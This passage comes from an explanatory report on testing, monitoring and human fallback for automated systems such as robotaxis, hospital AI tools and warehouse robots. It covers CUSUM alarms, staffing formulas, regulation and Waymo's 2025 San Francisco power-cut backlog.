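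For 95% confidence overall, each half can be held to 97.5%, so the car must stop for about 3,700 staged objects without a miss. In the direct test, the car would have met up to 3,000 objects, but with an average of at least 100 km of empty road between them. The staged test is a valid substitute only if the staged objects resemble the real ones. Stopping for 3,700 cardboard boxes in daylight does not show that the car will stop for a strip of black tyre at night.

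Simulation can save more, but its errors are harder to detect. One check is to recreate m real cases in the simulator and correct its overall result by the difference:

corrected rate = simulated rate + (real failures − simulated failures)/m.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 2,000 picks and fails 40 times. When engineers recreate the same picks in simulation, the robot fails 30 times, 25 of them on picks that also failed in reality. In a million further simulated picks with the same mix of goods, it fails 1.6% of the time. The simulation produced 10 fewer failures than reality over the 2,000 matched picks, so the corrected rate is 1.6% + 10/2,000, or 2.1%.

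The standard error of this estimate is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the 2,000 real picks alone. The million simulated picks therefore improved precision about as much as 1,900 more real picks would have. Running ten million simulated picks would hardly improve it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 picks on which the simulator and reality disagreed.

When failures are very rare, the real cases may include none. Engineers can then compare simulated and real rates of something more frequent, such as hard braking. If the simulator predicts 50 hard stops and the cars make 80 over the same driving, the ratio is 1.6, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.0. The simulated streets are therefore too easy. A ratio near 1 would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a simulator can predict hard braking accurately and still get crashes wrong.

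Developers have combined these methods for years. By 2020, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a trained operator aboard, and billions in simulation. Waymo (2020) described finding new scenarios through road driving, staging some of them on closed courses to build and check its simulator, and then validating the simulator against road driving again.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it. They gave virtual road testing their lowest rating for readiness, though they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A division of the car-parts supplier Continental funded the work. It would presumably benefit from shorter tests, which makes the finding that road testing is still needed more credible.

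### Errors that make the evidence look stronger

Testing only at convenient sites can understate a tool's failure rate. Suppose a vendor has 200 hospitals as potential customers, and its tool fails in 5% of cases at the 40 well-equipped ones and 12% at the other 160. If the vendor tests only at well-equipped hospitals, it will report 5% with a small margin of error, although the average across all 200 is 10.6%. A better method is to list all the intended sites, group them by size and equipment, and pick some at random from each group.

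A maker can make a system look more reliable by choosing its operating conditions after seeing the test results. Suppose a system has failed 10 times in 10,000 hours, and no condition is harder than any other. Its maker then tries 20 unrelated ways of picking out 30% of those hours, such as dry weekdays or wide roads. There is about a 44% chance that at least one of these selections contains no failures, and the maker can then present it as the operating domain. A buyer should ask for a list of conditions dated before the test, or for new results from the chosen domain.

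Failure-free hours from before a software update may not be good evidence about the new version. Suppose the old version ran for 100,000 hours and the new one has run for 2,000, both without a failure. Combining the hours gives an upper limit of 0.03 failures per 1,000 hours. The new version's hours alone give a limit of 1.5, which is 51 times higher. Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that changing most parts of a self-driving system in principle means revalidating the whole vehicle from scratch. Updates do introduce faults in practice. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, arrived in one.

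Ignoring all the old evidence would be wasteful, so one compromise is to count each old hour as a fraction w of a new one. If w is 0.1, the limit in this example is 3/12,000, or 0.25 per 1,000 hours. But nobody has a reliable way to choose w. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for using results from earlier systems, and they note that even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour.

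A team is safer keeping facts about the environment separate from facts about the software. The share of each condition and the Good–Turing estimate describe the site, so they remain valid after a software update if the site hasn't changed. Failure rates apply only to the version that was tested. After an update, the team can rerun every known condition in simulation and then focus its field tests on the conditions the change could affect.

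### The case against testing by volume

Many safety engineers think counting miles or hours is the wrong approach. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety", at least for deaths and injuries. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, add that the mileage figures come too late, because a company must decide to let the cars drive without a driver before it can collect driverless miles. Testing on public roads also exposes people to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Most miles are uneventful, so a large total may contain little evidence about the situations that matter.

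The alternative is a scenario-based argument. Engineers describe a type of event, such as another car cutting in, by a few quantities like speed and distance. They use traffic data to estimate how common each value is, divide the values into ranges, and test the system in a sample of the combinations. Weissensteiner and Stettinger propose two criteria for approval: the share of the operating domain that the tests cover and the uncertainty that the ranges introduce. This approach produces evidence before launch and helps show a regulator what the car can and can't do.

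However, with six quantities and ten ranges for each, one type of event has a million combinations. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that a general claim about the whole operating domain would require testing an unfeasible number of scenarios. A pass rate also doesn't give the failure rate in use. A car that passes 999 of 1,000 scenarios could be excellent or unacceptable, depending on how often it meets the one it failed.

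The most important reply is that a list of scenarios leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that testing by mileage alone is impractical, but argues that predetermined scenarios are not enough either. It proposes two tests. The first, like a driving exam, sets fixed tasks at several levels of risk. The second places the car in simulated traffic where dangerous events are more common than in reality, then reweights the results, as in step 3, to estimate the true crash rate. The second test can reveal failures that nobody planned for, if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

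Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason not to concentrate on exotic cases. The figure supports testing basic skills, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 1% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, they would have 11 times as many crashes per mile as ordinary ones.

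Scenario tests and mileage are more compatible than the dispute suggests. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that a safety argument should meet "global" limits on overall risk and separate limits for individual scenarios. Scenario tests can supply most of the evidence before launch, when the vehicles have driven few miles. Mileage after launch can then show whether the tests covered the right scenarios.

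The objection to volume is also stronger for rarer failures. For deaths on the road, even a large fleet needs more than a year of perfect driving. But if a hospital tool's maker claims no more than 1 error in 100 cases, 300 correctly handled cases are enough to support the claim. Ten delivery robots could complete the 3,000-hour test in less than two weeks.

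## Deciding what to monitor after release

Tests before release show how one version of the software performs under the test conditions. After release, the software, the sites and the people using it all change, so somebody has to keep counting failures and decide when a rise is large enough to act on.

### What a company-wide total hides

Suppose a company runs picking robots in 17 warehouses of equal size, and each averages 2 failures a month. If the failure rate doubles in one warehouse, the company's total rises from 34 a month to 36, an increase of only 6%, because that warehouse has 6% of the exposure. The total already varies by about 6 failures from month to month by chance (a standard deviation of √34), so nobody watching the total would suspect a problem.

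Over a year, the faulty warehouse would have 48 failures instead of 24, nearly five standard deviations above normal, while the company-wide total would be 432 instead of 408, little more than one standard deviation above normal. If a site has a share f of all exposure, the company-wide total takes 1/f times as long as the site's own count to provide equally strong evidence, which is 17 times as long here.

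A monitoring plan needs the total number of failures as well as the count for each site, because a fault that affects every site is easier to see in the total. If an update raises failures by 20% everywhere, each warehouse goes from 2 a month to 2.4, which is too small a change to see in one building, while the total goes from 34 to about 41.

### Setting up the plan

1. Choose what to count separately. Each large site should have its own count, and so should any condition in which a single mistake could be serious. Small sites can share a count with others like them. Record exposure as well as failures, including the number of times the system met each serious condition.
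2. Set a baseline, the failure rate to expect when nothing is wrong. It should come from live use or a silent trial at the site.
3. Choose an alarm rule before the data arrive, so that nobody can explain away a bad month afterwards.
4. Name the person who acts on each alarm, what that person may do (restrict the system, switch it off, call the maker) and how soon. An alarm that goes to a shared mailbox protects nobody.

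Developers' own results are a poor baseline for monitoring. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict breathing complications around surgery. Only 9 tested a model on data from a different institution. Two studies that followed a model over time within the same institution found that its performance dropped substantially.

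If the system performs badly at a site from the first day, a baseline taken from live use will reflect that poor performance, and no alarm will follow. The assessor should therefore compare the baseline with the maker's claim before relying on it.

### A cumulative-sum chart

One bad month is weak evidence, but several slightly bad months in a row can be strong evidence. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

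1. Choose the baseline count μ<sub>0</sub> and the higher count μ<sub>1</sub> that would justify action. For one of the warehouses, these could be 2 and 4 failures a month.
2. Calculate the monthly allowance k = (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)/ln(μ<sub>1</sub>/μ<sub>0</sub>). Here it is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, which rounds to 3.
3. Each month, add the number of failures to the running sum and subtract k. If the result is negative, set it to 0.
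4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

In this example h is 4, and a fault begins in month 5.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 (alarm) |

A healthy warehouse has 5 or more failures in about one month out of 19, so no single month here is remarkable, but the run of three months triggers the alarm.

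A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These averages assume that failures arrive independently at a steady rate:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms, one warehouse | Time between false alarms, all 17 | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 months | 1 month | 2.4 months |
| 4 | 7 years | 5 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 | 34 years | 2 years | 6.2 months |

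A threshold of 2 looks tolerable for one warehouse, but a head office watching all 17 would investigate a false alarm every month and would probably start ignoring the alarms. A simpler rule, raising an alarm after any month with 6 or more failures, does slightly worse than a CUSUM with a threshold of 4. The simpler rule gives a false alarm every 5 years and takes 4.7 months to detect a doubling.

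The results depend heavily on the baseline. A year of records at 2 failures a month contains only 24 failures, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about 20%. If the true normal rate is 2.4 a month, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every 30 months instead of every 7 years. The baseline and the allowance k should also scale with exposure, so both should double if a warehouse doubles its picking hours.

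If several failures share a cause, as when robotaxis enter the same closed lane on one day, the team should count them as one incident and record the number of cars separately.

Problems take longer to detect at small sites because there are few failures to count. A warehouse a quarter of the size has 2 failures every four months. If the team updates its chart every four months and lowers the threshold to 2, false alarms come about every 5 years, but detecting a doubled failure rate takes nearly 10 months. Before detection, the small site has about 5 extra failures, compared with 8 at the larger warehouse, but its users face the doubled risk for more than twice as long.

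### Borrowing strength from similar sites

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating a small site alone and merging it into the total. It estimates how a site's failure rate compares with what similar sites would lead one to expect:

estimated ratio = (a + observed failures)/(a + expected failures).

The number a shows how much weight the other sites get. It is roughly 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the sites' true failure rates divided by their average. If s is 0.4, a is about 6.

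Suppose a small warehouse was expected to have 3 failures in six months but had 6. Its own record suggests a failure rate twice the normal one. With a at 6, the estimate is 12/9, or 1.33 times normal. A large site with 120 failures where 60 were expected has an estimate of 126/66, or 1.91 times normal, because its own record outweighs those of the other sites.

Under the same model (a gamma distribution for the sites' rates and a Poisson distribution for the counts), the chance that the small warehouse's true failure rate was at least 1.5 times normal was 12% before the six months began and 30% afterwards. A 30% chance justifies sending an engineer to look, but probably not switching the robots off.

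But partial pooling pulls every small site's estimate towards the average, even when the site really has gone wrong. If the small warehouse's rate has doubled, the estimate of 1.33 is too low and delays the response. The method also depends on choosing comparable sites. The baseline for a cold store with frost on the packaging should not come from 16 heated warehouses.

Similar small sites can also share a chart. Ten small warehouses that average 0.5 failures a month each will average 5 a month together, or 2 every 12 days. If the shared chart were updated every 12 days with a threshold of 4, it would reveal a doubling of the failure rate across the group in about seven weeks, with a false alarm about every three years. It would take much longer to reveal a fault at only one of the ten.

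### Input alarms and outcome alarms

All of these charts depend on information about which outputs were wrong, which often arrives late. A hospital may not know for days whether a patient had sepsis, and someone then has to review the record. An input alarm avoids the wait by comparing incoming data with the data used to build the system. It could go off the same day a hospital replaces its laboratory analyser.

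*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) recommends input alarms because the correct answers aren't available in live use. It also warns that flagging every harmless change produces many false alarms, which fits the evidence from tissue images and tabular data. An input alarm can also fail to go off when an input's meaning changes.

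Flehmig and colleagues propose a second layer that shows the operator how the system reached its output, so that the operator can judge whether the unfamiliar input has caused a problem. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no field trial.

A second, more direct layer of monitoring is to check some of the tool's answers. Suppose a tool is normally wrong in 5% of cases. After an input alarm, specialists label 200 recent cases, and the hospital restricts the tool if at least 16 are wrong. If the error rate has not changed, the chance of restricting the tool needlessly is under 5%. If the error rate has doubled, the chance of catching it is about 86%. At $20 a case, each check costs $4,000, so an alarm every month would cost $48,000 a year. A large hospital can afford this, but a small one may have to limit the alarm to a few inputs it knows matter.

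A third option in driving is to monitor near misses, which are more common than crashes and are known immediately. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, describes a European Commission paper that tested such indicators on data from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time left before a collision with an AUROC of 0.83.

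Near-crashes were almost four times as common as crashes in that study. If the two rise together, a chart that takes four months to show a doubling in crashes would take about one month to show a doubling in near-crashes. But the study covered human drivers, and an automated car can fail in other ways. For example, a robotaxi that drives into an empty closed lane may keep a safe distance from everything ahead of it. Near-crash counts are therefore a useful addition to counts of rule violations and crashes, but not a replacement for them.

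### Adjusting the plan for diversity

A company with very different sites should keep more separate counts, but not too many, because a count with few failures is slow to show a change. If a warehouse's 2 monthly failures are split evenly among ten conditions, each condition has one failure every five months, and a chart with a threshold of 4 would take about three and a half years to reveal a doubling of that rate. For a rare condition with serious consequences, investigating each failure is better than waiting for a chart.

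New sites also need a longer probation when existing sites differ more, because the others' records say less about what to expect. A new site's failure rate is known to within about 25% (one standard deviation) once a plus the expected number of failures reaches 16. For a site that expects 2 failures a month, this gives:

| Spread between sites, s | Weight of other sites, a | Failures needed at the new site | Probation |
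|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | None | A brief check that the site is comparable |
| 0.4 | 6 | 10 | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 14 | 7 months |

During probation, the operator can limit the hours of use and have a person review more of the system's work.

Every fix and every new software version needs its own check, because a fix may fail, as Waymo's school-bus update showed. The team should restart its count for each new version, with the running sum at half the threshold instead of 0. With a threshold of 4, this cuts the average time to detect a doubled failure rate from 4.2 months to 2.9. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 85 months to 78. The team also has to count encounters with the condition it tried to fix, or it can't tell whether the fix worked.

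### What the law requires

The draft UN rules for automated driving rely heavily on monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they put more weight on safety management, the safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A regulator could not calculate the failure rate in each city from these reports alone, because that also requires knowing how much the vehicles drove there.

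The UN rules are not yet in force. Governments have until the end of January 2027 to object to draft Regulation No. 185, and objections from more than a fifth of the parties would block it, according to the United Nations. Governments are already discussing amendments. In October the European Commission proposed measurable definitions of reportable occurrences, recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit link from findings to corrective action. Britain pointed out that the text does not define "area of operation", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without a definition, a manufacturer could meet any requirement for local results by treating a whole country as one area.

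The European Union's approval rule for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report specified data from use to the approval authorities, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The European Commission amended the rule in March through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which is in force.

In the United States, the crash reports that robotaxi operators must file don't include mileage, so they aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for each city. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and the new version may include a chapter on continuous safety monitoring. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

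For medical devices, too, American law requires manufacturers to report individual events, namely deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages plans for monitoring performance after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding on manufacturers. Neither the reporting duty nor the draft gives a hospital the right to see a device's failure rates at other hospitals.

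Article 72 of the EU AI Act takes a broader approach, requiring providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor performance throughout a system's life under a written plan. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan. Article 72 does not require results broken down by site, though the template could.

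Article 72 also does not apply to cars, tractors, aircraft or marine equipment, which fall under separate EU laws. The July amendment removed machinery, including many factory robots, from its scope. Among the sectors compared here, the article therefore matters mainly for hospitals.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the EU AI Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 to a group of regulated products that includes medical devices. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk don't apply until 2 August 2028, so it is hard to see which devices the duties can bind before then. Systems already on the market by 2 August 2028 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission had also not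 published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared.

A buyer who wants local results will usually have to require them in the contract. A useful clause would cover monthly failures and exposure by site, serious condition and software version, along with the date each version reached each site.

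## Deciding how much human fallback to provide

Monitoring can take months to show that a system is failing more often, but the person providing human fallback has to deal with each failure while it is happening. The value of fallback therefore depends on how that person learns of the failure and how much time is left to act.

### What each kind of fallback can catch

| Fallback | Time available | Can deal with | Cannot deal with |
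|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate takeover, such as by a safety driver | Seconds | Errors that an attentive person sees, even if the system has not detected them | Very sudden errors; errors during a lapse of attention |
| Remote advice to a stopped or slow vehicle | Seconds to minutes | Situations the system flags as uncertain | Confident errors; lost connections; breakdowns |
| Review before action, such as a doctor checking an alert | Minutes to hours | False alarms and poor suggestions | Patients for whom no alert appears |
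| Retrieval on site | Often tens of minutes | Vehicles that remote staff can't get moving | Harm done before the crew arrives |

Remote advice and review begin only when the system produces a request or an alert. A robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will drive in without requesting help. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and flags 70 of them, and staff correct 90% of those flagged. That leaves 37 errors. Correcting every flagged error would reduce this to 30, but a system that flagged 90 errors would reduce it to 19 even if staff still corrected only 90% of them.

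Some failures, such as a flat battery, need a person at the scene because remote advice cannot get the car moving. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes how holiday gridlock in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours.

### How many people a fleet needs

The basic staffing calculation is

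people busy = units × requests per unit per hour × handling time in hours.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making 0.5 requests an hour that take 2 minutes to handle, would keep an average of 1,000 × 0.5 × 2/60, or about 17 people, busy. Handling time should include the time a person needs to understand the scene. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, adds that switching between vehicles matters too. If switching adds 30 seconds to each request, the average rises to about 21 people.

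Seventeen people on duty would still be too few, because requests bunch together by chance. Call centres handle this with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. If A is the average number busy and N is the number on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is

X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A<sup>N−1</sup>/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A<sup>N</sup>/N!) × N/(N − A).

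| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 5.4 minutes |
| 20 | 34% | 12 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | Under 1 second |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but one closed street can stop ten cars together. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied staffing for requests that arrive in batches in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. Their batches came from a single vehicle sending many possible scenarios to several people, but the same problem arises when many vehicles request help at once. If the invented fleet's requests came in groups of ten, it would need more than 25 people 23% of the time, compared with 2% if the requests were independent.

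If a citywide event causes every vehicle to make 6 requests an hour, the fleet needs 200 people to answer them. Suppose only 25 are on duty and a car can't continue until someone answers. They can handle 750 requests an hour, enough to keep about 100 cars moving while the other 900 wait for or receive help. Half the fleet would be stopped within about seven minutes.

The yearly average would barely show this risk, because five hours of such demand would raise the average number of people needed by only 0.1. In a larger example from Goodall, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country if all American driving were automated and each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But Boston alone would need 147,000 if every vehicle on the road there needed a remote driver at the same moment.

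### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

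In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said some traffic signals were dark from noon but caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA appears to confuse stops with vehicles when it says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The stops don't give a failure rate for dark signals, since some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

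The delays affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the ride service was suspended, because the suspension did not immediately clear the streets.

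Other parts of the fallback were vulnerable too. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could leave cars needing help and unable to reach it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Advising each car separately may not clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

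Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This explanation is largely persuasive because the cars could cross dark signals, but the software's requests for confirmation created the demand staff could not meet. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

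Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Its cars can then cross intersections there without contacting remote staff, according to a company director cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the staffing formula, this reduces the number of requests instead of adding staff. Reducing requests is the only practical way to cope with a tenfold rise in them.

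However, the change removes a human check. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, by the rule of three. Some of those crossings had human confirmation, so they are weaker evidence about cars crossing alone, which Waymo needs to test separately.

California has since set a standard for part of the fallback. From 1 July 2026, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly. They must also report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away, and whether several got stuck at once. The 30-second limit doesn't apply to cars waiting for advice, so a company could meet it and still have a long queue of cars.

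### What companies disclose

In early 2026, seven American companies answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. The table draws on those letters, including the one from the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026).

| Company | Where remote staff work | Number of staff | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 on duty | No, apart from a 2 mph tool never used outside training |
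| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Not given | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "Relatively small" | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | No |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the United States, and only they handle the most complex events, such as collisions. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, according to Senator Markey's office. But Waymo's staffing limits how often its vehicles can get help. If each request takes 2 minutes, 70 people can answer at most 2,100 an hour, or 0.7 for each of its 3,000 vehicles. If each takes 30 seconds, the limit is 2.8 per vehicle per hour. In a surge where each vehicle makes 6 two-minute requests an hour, 70 people could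 support only 350 vehicles.

The senator's office also criticised the signal delay for overseas staff. Waymo reports a median delay of 250 milliseconds for its agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. That difference could matter for remote driving, but when a stopped car needs advice, the wait for a free agent matters far more, since a two-minute wait is 1,200 times as long as the extra tenth of a second.

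Remote driving needs many more people than remote advice does. In one scenario in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 0.45 remote drivers per truck could complete over 95% of the planned distance on schedule if trucks could wait an average of 10 to 15 minutes for a driver. That is about 19 times Waymo's ratio of staff to vehicles. Where a vehicle waits also matters, since a truck can spend 15 minutes in a depot without blocking an ambulance.

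### How well people respond

**Takeover time.** *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers taking over from automation, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and 575 metres in 19.79.

These experiments may make people look quicker than they would be in ordinary use. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), people in a driving simulator did a memory task while the car drove itself. Each person received nine takeover requests, which came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and 7 seconds before a collision. A safety driver may go days without intervening, and is unlikely to be as ready as someone who expects a request within a minute. *Multidimensional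 Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to make their first reactions, such as looking back at the road.

Watching for rare failures is hard even for motivated people. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that. People also miss things because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

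People who receive too many warnings start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so part of the fall could be because visits with more reminders were more complicated. Alert fatigue is still a concern for a hospital like Michigan's, where staff would see nearly seven false sepsis alarms for every correct one.

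Fallback staff therefore risk getting too little practice in uniform settings and too many requests in diverse ones. Suppose one person on shore covers 20 ships, each of which needs help once per 1,000 hours. That person gets a request about every 50 hours and has little chance to practise. In the invented robotaxi fleet, each of 25 people handles 20 requests an hour, which takes 40 minutes and leaves little room for a surge.

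Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Staff in uniform settings therefore need regular drills in diagnosing unusual problems as well as in using the controls. In diverse settings, cutting unnecessary requests and protecting breaks is more useful. May Mobility, for example, gives its remote staff 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

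### Can fallback hide a weak system?

One objection to human fallback is that it can make a weak system look reliable. Suppose system A makes 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 hours and people correct 90% of them, while system B makes 1 and has no human help. Both leave 1 uncorrected error per 1,000 hours, so a buyer who sees only that figure can't tell them apart. But if a surge overwhelms the staff and they correct nothing, A's failure rate rises tenfold while B's stays the same.

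The reply is that the public experiences the AI and its human support as one system, so their combined record is the right measure of harm. A system that asks for help when it is unsure may also be safer than one that guesses, and penalising every request would encourage developers to build systems that guess. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so a raw count of requests would exaggerate their dependence on people.

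This reply justifies using fallback but not keeping its frequency secret. A company could publish how many requests needed an answer, what share of those answers changed what the vehicle did, and the longest waits. It could also delay or withhold help in simulation and on closed courses to measure how the system performs alone. An assessor who can't get these figures should treat the reliability claim as valid only for the staffing level and request rate at which the company measured it.

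### Choosing a fallback or narrowing the operating domain

Sometimes it is better to avoid running the system in a condition than to provide human fallback for it. Suppose night-time road closures make up 5% of the invented fleet's driving but cause 40% of its requests for help. Avoiding them would cut the average number of people busy with requests from 17 to 10, but would also reduce the service by 5%.

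Narrowing works only if the operator can recognise the condition before the system enters it. Operators can use forecasts to anticipate floods, but they get no warning of a police traffic break. Waymo avoided that problem by withdrawing from freeways entirely, which left its cars mainly on local roads and minor state highways, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Such a broad exclusion has a drawback beyond lost business, because some passengers will make the same trips in human-driven cars.

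An operator can also narrow the domain temporarily. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. California's regulator can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller operating area, instead of having to suspend or revoke a company's permit. Any such limit needs a trigger set in advance and a safe way to clear vehicles already on the road. The new shipping code similarly requires a tested fallback before a voyage.

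| Type of diversity | Main fallback | What to test | When to narrow the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many conditions at one site | Remote advice, or review before action | Waiting times at the busiest hour | A few conditions cause most of the requests |
| Large differences between sites | Local staff who review outputs during probation | Whether staff know the site's rules, equipment and patients | The site has nobody qualified to check outputs |
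| Rare, dangerous conditions | Immediate takeover if a person has time to act | Whether people respond after long quiet periods | People can't respond in time, or the system doesn't recognise the condition |
| Gradual change over time | Regular review of a sample of outputs | Whether reviewers find errors the system did not flag | The error rate passes a limit set in advance |
| One event that affects every unit | A fleet-wide instruction, with crews for retrieval | A drill with ten times the usual requests and a failed phone network | Expected requests exceed what staff can answer |
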